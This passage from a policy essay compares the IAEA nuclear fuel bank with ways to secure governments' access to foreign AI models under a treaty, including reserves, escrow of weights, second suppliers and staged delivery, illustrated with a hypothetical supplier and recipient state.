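The IAEA fuel bank protects countries from the kind of interruption India suffered, and does so without helping them make their own fuel. The idea dates to Eisenhower, but the present bank began in 2006, when the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Governments added more than $100 million, and the agency's board approved the bank in 2010.

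The IAEA's fuel bank opened in October 2019 with a promise to sell low-enriched uranium to a member whose supply had failed and who could not buy fuel elsewhere. The bank holds 90 tonnes, enough to power a large city for three years, according to the IAEA. That is about three reactor loads, whereas the commercial market provides more than 380 a year (Rauf, 2015). The bank could help one country through an emergency but could not replace a major supplier.

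Setting up the fuel bank took much longer than raising the money. The IAEA and Kazakhstan spent nearly three and a half years negotiating the terms for hosting it. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency also needed Russia's agreement to move the fuel across Russian territory. Some suppliers wanted the right to approve each later sale of uranium they had provided. The agency's staff objected because this would have let individual governments block sales from a bank designed to protect its customers from such decisions.

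To draw on the bank, a customer must accept inspection of all its nuclear material, have no safeguards dispute before the agency's board, and pay to replace what it takes. These conditions would have excluded India in 1980 and would exclude Iran now. The bank therefore protects countries in good standing from commercial failures and political disputes, but it does not protect a country whose supplier has cut it off over an unresolved suspicion.

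No country had asked for fuel from the IAEA's bank when The Astana Times published *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. This could mean that the market works well, or that the bank deters suppliers from threatening to cut off fuel. It is weak evidence that the bank has discouraged enrichment, since customers don't have to give up the right to enrich. A reserve of AI models would need more upkeep, because uranium can sit in a steel cylinder for years without deteriorating, while a stored model falls behind as better ones appear.

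### Interrupted access to AI

Governments that buy foreign AI have already seen how quickly the terms can change. The American limits on chip exports to most countries, announced in January 2025, lasted only until May. Still, *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the limits showed other countries that the United States was willing and able to control their access to computing power. It notes that even close allies were calling for alternatives to American suppliers.

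China's access changed more abruptly. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July it said it would grant the licences. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips contained back doors, and officials discouraged companies from buying them. Although the supply had resumed, the Chinese government no longer wanted to depend on it.

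Access can also arrive late. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a deal that would let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Emirati company G42 then waited six months, until November, for the US Commerce Department to authorise a first instalment, the equivalent of up to 35,000 chips. That figure is not directly comparable with the 500,000, most of which were due to go to American companies for their own data centres in the Emirates.

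Companies cut off customers too. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after reports that Israeli military intelligence had used Microsoft's systems for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The same month, Anthropic stopped selling its models to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. In 2026 it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. The companies had serious reasons for each decision, but a foreign health ministry could reasonably conclude that its own access depended on the judgement of an American company.

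Many governments are funding domestic AI. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for large AI data centres, and in August South Korea chose five teams to build national models. China has put close to $100 billion into a state fund for its chip industry. It is unclear how much of this spending responds to interrupted access. China set up its chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad American controls on AI chips, and European governments also want the jobs. The interruptions have probably strengthened plans that would have existed anyway.

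### Ways to secure an AI supply

For the safest tools, the simplest remedy is for Ostra to hand over the model weights. Velden's hospitals could then run the diagnostic tool themselves, and Ostra would keep some leverage by supplying improved versions only while Velden complied. Tools such as protein-design systems are harder cases because they are too dangerous for Velden to hold but could become just as important to it.

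Members could have an international agency hold copies of these tools, and chips to run them, in a third country. If Ostra withdrew its own service without good reason, the agency would take over and apply the same filters. The security risk depends on the size of the reserve. At the chip speeds the superintelligence agreement assumes, four H100 chips would take about eight years to reach its training cap of 10^24 operations. A reserve of 1,000 chips, which could serve many countries, would take about 12 days. A host government that seized such a reserve could use it for a banned programme, so inspectors would have to watch it like any other large cluster. The reserve would also give spies another place to steal the weights from. As with the fuel bank, it would be dependable only if Ostra gave up its veto over who used it.

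A second supplier may be cheaper to arrange. If Ostra and another country each had a 10% chance of stopping supply in a given year, and their decisions were independent, the chance of both stopping in the same year would be 1%. But Ostra's allies might well stop when it did. A supplier that always acted independently could also keep serving Velden after a real breach, and Velden could send one supplier the requests that the other had refused. The suppliers would need to tell each other which requests they had refused and agree in advance what would make them both stop.

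They could agree to cut Velden off only after a joint finding that it had broken the treaty. This would protect the hospitals from a trade dispute, but investigations are slow. The IAEA's board took three years to find Iran in breach after its hidden nuclear programme was exposed, and in that time Velden could do great harm with a protein-design system. A compromise would let Ostra refuse any dangerous request immediately and suspend the whole service for, say, 30 days, after which it would have to restore access unless a panel had confirmed the breach. The choice of panel members would matter as much as the deadline. If one of Velden's allies had a veto, the panel might never find a breach, and if Ostra's allies had a majority, Velden would have little reason to trust it.

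Escrow would protect Velden even if Ostra stopped cooperating. Software companies already leave copies of their code with a third party, which releases them if the company goes out of business. An escrow agent could hold Ostra's weights in the same way and release them if Ostra stopped the service without a joint finding. But nobody could undo a mistaken release to Velden, so releasing the weights only to another approved host would be safer. Velden would also need proof that the stored copy worked. Its doctors could test a diagnostic tool by sending the same scans to the stored and live versions and comparing the answers, and would have to repeat the test after every update.

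Staged delivery would reduce what either side could lose at once. Velden might first open its large data centres to inspectors in return for the diagnostic tool, then move its chips into monitored sites in return for hosted protein design. The North Korean deal shows that such exchanges can fail. If this one did, Velden could restart idle chips in a day, whereas Ostra could never take back what Velden's scientists had learned from the tools. Ostra should begin with tools that Velden's scientists would learn little from, and save the more sensitive ones until Velden has taken steps that are hard to reverse, such as handing over surplus chips. The treaty should also specify what Velden gets if a delivery is late, as the oil was meant to compensate North Korea while it waited for the reactors.

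### Whether dependence holds a state in

A supplier might object to all these protections, arguing that a dependent state is less likely to defect. Taiwan's reliance on the United States for reactor fuel and defence helped American officials stop its weapons work. In the hospital example, Velden would be more hesitant to cheat with 150 radiologists than with 400.

But dependence also makes joining riskier. In the earlier example, Ostra's safer package was worth 8 a year to Velden, and a banned programme was worth 4 without any deal. Suppose Velden would lose 30 in disrupted services after a sudden cut-off, or only 5 if it used 1 a year to maintain a domestic backup. The value of joining then depends on how often Ostra is likely to cut the supply without a breach.

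| Yearly chance of an unprovoked cut-off | Domestic backup | Value of joining | Detection rate needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No | 7.2 | 15% |
| 15% | No | 2.3 | Velden does not join |
| 15% | Yes | 5.1 | 50% |

If the supply is reliable, Velden joins without paying for a backup, and inspectors need only a 15% chance of catching it to deter cheating. If the supply is unreliable, Velden joins only with a backup. It then has much less to lose from being cut off, so inspectors need a 50% chance. In this example, Ostra has the most leverage over Velden when it has given up the freedom to cut the supply for reasons other than cheating.

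A real government might build a backup even with a reliable supplier. Dennis and colleagues list technological self-determination among the main reasons for sharing AI, and even a foreign service that never fails will not satisfy a government with that goal. A tool-only treaty would let Velden build its own narrow tools. A small diagnostic model would do little to help it build a general one, but a large domestic chip industry would help much more. CNAS recommends that the United States support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for frontier computing of their own. The same reasoning favours a dependable supply under a treaty, because each interruption gives Velden another reason to invest in the chips and engineers it would need for a banned programme.

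Dependence, like exclusion, puts less pressure on a near rival than on Pelos, which could not replace what it lost. The rival might still prefer a reliable supply to paying to duplicate it, but the supplier's threat to cut it off will probably weaken as the rival's own tools improve.
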